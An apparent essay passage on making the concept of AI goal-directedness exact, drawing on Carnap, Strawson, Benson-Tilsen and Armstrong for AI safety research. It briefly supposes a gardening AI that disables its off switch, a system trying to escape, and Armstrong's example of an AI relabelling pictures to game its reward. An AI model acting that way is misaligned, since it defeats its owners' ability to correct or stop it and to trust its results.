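Wanting will probably be harder to make exact than temperature was. Goal-directedness has no agreed standard case that anybody can reproduce, as freezing water and steam are for temperature. Even a rock is a doubtful choice for zero, because it is perfectly coherent by the measure of error that Hägele and colleagues used.

Regnault's assumption of a single value may also be false for goal-directedness. A kettle has one temperature regardless of its intended use, but a gardening system might pursue roses strongly and vegetables weakly, then start building a swimming pool as soon as someone asked. Two good measures could disagree about such a system because it has no single degree of goal-directedness. Developers also keep the AI systems that score well, which has no parallel in measuring the temperature of water.

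Temperature also appears in simple laws. If the absolute temperature of an ideal gas in a sealed flask doubles, so does its pressure. Researchers have no comparable law about goal-directedness. Carnap recognised that some psychological concepts might have no adequate numerical replacement, and recommended looking for useful comparisons or categories in those cases. The best available replacement for goal-directedness may therefore be a comparison such as "more persistent than".

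### Does a new concept change the subject?

Even a successful replacement can leave people's original question unanswered. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that to give rules for exact scientific concepts is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

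Pinder argues that this objection is subtler than it looks, because it depends on what concepts are for. Suppose a bath feels warm to one man and cold to another, and they wonder whether the water is really either. Learning that it is 31 degrees doesn't settle the question. Their puzzle comes from the way people talk about how things feel, and scientists designed the concept of temperature for a different purpose.

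Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. He argued that a bacteriologist who cuts samples with a microtome, a machine for making very thin slices, isn't evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, supports Carnap's method but thinks this reply fails, because the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's questioner wants to understand the ordinary concept.

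Maher replies more convincingly that an exact concept can help with an ordinary question without settling it alone. Trying to state the question exactly may show that it was incomplete. If the exact concept has matched the ordinary one in other cases, that is some reason to expect a match in this one. People can also translate an argument that uses the exact concept back into ordinary words and see whether it still seems sound.

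This reply works well for an owner who asks whether her gardening system wants to keep running. To make the question exact, she has to specify the system's instructions and the obstacles it would face. If she then finds that it would disable its off switch, she has learned what she needed to know. But a lonely man who asks whether his chatbot wants his company may be asking whether it feels anything for him, which a persistence score doesn't measure.

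Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, calls the deliberate revision of concepts highly contested, and notes that some critics think it is impossible or possible only in a very restricted sense. Brun (2015) describes explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes, and distinguishes this from making them more exact for purely practical reasons. By that standard, a safety inspector could choose a good cut-off score for practical use without explicating a concept.

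### Where to begin

AI researchers disagree about whether to start from the old concept or from what the new one is needed for. Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman started from the old one. They reviewed existing work on goal-directedness, collected people's intuitions about it, and set out criteria for judging proposed definitions.

Intuitions can expose a bad definition of goal-directedness. One researcher imagined a zebra swimming across a river as fast as it can, and wanted it to count as equally goal-directed whether or not a crocodile catches it. A definition that measured only success would fail this test. But people worried about dangerous machines also care about success, since a system that tries to escape but can't is less dangerous than one that can.

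A critic of Shimi's approach thought agency probably has no formal definition, just as tables and democracy have none. The critic preferred to start with the kinds of thinking that would make an advanced AI dangerous, such as long-term planning, then identify traits that add a lot of danger but little ability. Developers could try to keep those traits from arising in training. Shimi replied that there is probably a core concept close to human goal-directedness, and that it would be more efficient to find it first and then adapt it to AI safety. He also accepted that the two approaches differed less than he had thought.

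Benson-Tilsen thinks that settling on an exact definition too early can lose what made a concept promising. In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, he imagines someone who hopes to make AI safe by making it honest, because a fully honest mind would reveal everything that affects its plans. To make this idea exact, the person trains a second program to read facts from the AI's internal activity, such as where the cheese is in a maze. Researchers can test this program on facts they already know, but it may fail on ideas that are new to them. The AI may also represent something in a form that the program doesn't recognise. The exact version therefore doesn't cover the whole mind, as the original hope required.

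He doesn't think people can simply abandon the concept of wanting either. A very useful AI will probably choose actions for their consequences, so something must determine which consequences it pursues. Anyone who stops talking about wants will still need a concept for that something, and may reinvent the old one badly under another name.

Benson-Tilsen therefore proposes revising many concepts together. For example, describing a corrigible system as one that believes it is flawed relies on ideas of belief, self and flaw that also need work. Researchers would collect examples, intuitions, formal versions and contradictions for each concept, so that progress on one could help with the others. Carnap, by contrast, worked on one concept at a time. In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen compares a single sharply defined notion to a small patch of a net rather than a whole net.

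Benson-Tilsen calls his method the obvious thing to try and doesn't promise that it will work. One reader thought researchers should concentrate on the confused concepts and leave alone the established ones from fields such as logic and probability. It would also be hard to tell whether the work was going well. Regnault could see when two thermometers disagreed, but a group revising thirty concepts at once might go on for years without any such check. Benson-Tilsen's final standard, that the concepts should help people specify a mind's effects, is of little use in choosing between two half-finished revisions.

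### When the signs of a concept come apart

Stuart Armstrong has studied what to do when people or machines apply a concept to cases unlike those they formed it from. He calls the concept's breakdown in such cases model splintering, and the attempt to extend the concept to them concept extrapolation. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes an AI whose reward depends on pictures of people. Every picture of a smiling person has the word "happy" written on it, and every other picture has "sad". The AI then gains the ability to change the words, and produces pictures of unsmiling people labelled "happy".

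While expressions and words always matched, the AI didn't need to distinguish between them. Armstrong wants the AI to notice when they no longer match, and to generate several candidates for what its reward might have meant. The candidates worth considering depend on which features stop occurring together. In another example, each image shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could sort the images by any curve of the zero. If the program then sees many images of a zero above a one, it has reason to treat the top and bottom digits as the features that matter.

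People's concept of wanting is in a similar position. An AI with the gardener's persistence but not her restraint is like the picture with the wrong word on it. Following Armstrong's example, researchers could keep several candidate concepts and use the machines they encounter to work out which distinctions matter.

Researchers might also keep more than one candidate concept permanently. Armstrong says the everyday idea of a hot day has two direct descendants, the physicist's concept of temperature and the study of how heat feels. Wanting could divide similarly, into one concept for prediction and another for how wanting feels.

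Armstrong thinks that no theory shows that attempts to extend a concept safely must succeed or must fail, and that we will learn more from experiments. He strongly believes that an AI trained on videos of happy people could find the idea of actual happy people fairly easily, even though "make videos like these" fits its training data better. He says he hasn't proved this.

### Comparing the candidates

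Researchers and philosophers have proposed several replacements for wanting. Soares proposes persistence through obstacles. Others are the fit between a system's choices and a utility function, a goal found in the system's internal machinery, and Benson-Tilsen's idea of effects that people can specify. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed "quasi-desires". Roughly, a system has a quasi-desire for something if people can interpret its behaviour as showing a desire for that thing, whether or not the system has real desires or feelings. Dennett's view is similar, except that he thought such a system really did have desires.

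A concept for strong optimisers must meet two demands besides Carnap's four. It should help people work out what would change a system's effects, and it should still apply after the system learns and changes. The example of fungi and lichens showed why learning matters, and *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* makes a similar point about preferences in general.

The ratings in this table are editorial judgements, not research findings.

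| Candidate | Similar to wanting? | Exact? | Fruitful? | Simple? | Shows how to change effects? | Applies after learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence through obstacles | Partly | Only with a list of obstacles | Fairly | Yes | No | If tests keep up with ability |
| Predictive fit to a utility function | Partly | Yes | Mostly untested outside small tasks | For mice, but perhaps not for gardens | No | If outcomes keep their meaning |
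| Identified internal mechanism | Unclear | If found | Very, if found | Probably not | If editing it works | Unknown |
| Specifiable direction of effects | Slightly | Not yet | Very, if achieved | No | Yes, by definition | Yes, by definition |
| Quasi-desires | Very | Depends on the rules of interpretation | Fairly | Yes | No | If people reinterpret the system |

Persistence is easy to observe and needs little theory, but an owner who knows that her system is persistent doesn't know how to make it grow vegetables. The fit to a utility function is more exact but has the same weakness. Someone who knows that a mouse scores 0.53 bits for cheese still doesn't know how to interest it in carrots.

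Quasi-desires let people keep talking almost as they do now. But observers who disagreed about a system's quasi-desires, as Brown and Jones did about Ella's desires, would need other evidence to decide between their predictions.

An internal mechanism could provide that evidence. If editing it reliably changed what the system pursued, people would also know what to change. So far, experiments such as the maze study provide only weak evidence that editing has this reliable effect. If an AI's values are spread across its whole mind, as Benson-Tilsen thinks human values are, there may be no separate goal to find. Learning could also alter the mechanism after researchers found it.

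The idea of specifiable effects meets both extra demands only because its definition includes them. It therefore describes what people need from a concept without yet giving them one, just as "a car that never crashes" describes a desirable car without explaining how to build it.

No single candidate is enough, but they could be combined. Persistence could be used to rank systems, as a thermoscope ranks temperatures without assigning numbers. Where that ranking proved reliable, a utility function might add numbers. Knowledge of the mechanism could then explain the numbers and show where they stop being reliable, as the freezing point of mercury explains Gmelin's reading. The test of success would be whether researchers could specify effects. This plan works only if the candidates measure related things, which researchers can check.

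### Tests for a successful candidate

Researchers could first test a new concept of goal-directedness on systems whose goals they know. They could build some that search for a stated outcome, some that follow a fixed list of moves, and some that change goals on command. Someone who didn't know which was which would then use the concept to sort them. If the sorting failed, there would be little reason to trust the concept on a system whose goals nobody knew.

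Different teams should also reach similar answers using their own obstacles and prompts. If they don't, they may need to state the goal and circumstances more precisely, or divide the concept in two, as Carnap did with confirmation.

Before using a new measure on stronger systems, researchers should check that it agrees with the old one on systems that both can handle. They should also compare results from different kinds of evidence. If a system's behaviour suggests it is pursuing healthy roses, but its internal activity suggests it is pursuing high sensor readings, researchers should find out why the results disagree before relying on either.

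The concept should help an owner change what the system does. If she decides she would rather have vegetables, she or an engineer should be able to choose an adjustment and write down its expected effects before making it. The system should then grow beans as skilfully as it grew roses and still leave the neighbour's sycamore alone.

The researchers should repeat these tests after the system has learned about fungi and gained a better planner and new tools. They may need harder obstacles, but they shouldn't change the definition just to fit the new results. Otherwise, the concept wouldn't help predict the effects of the next round of learning.

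People should also be able to use the results to answer ordinary questions. If a system's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, its owner should be able to work out whether she can safely leave it running unsupervised for a month, and whether the off switch will still work afterwards.
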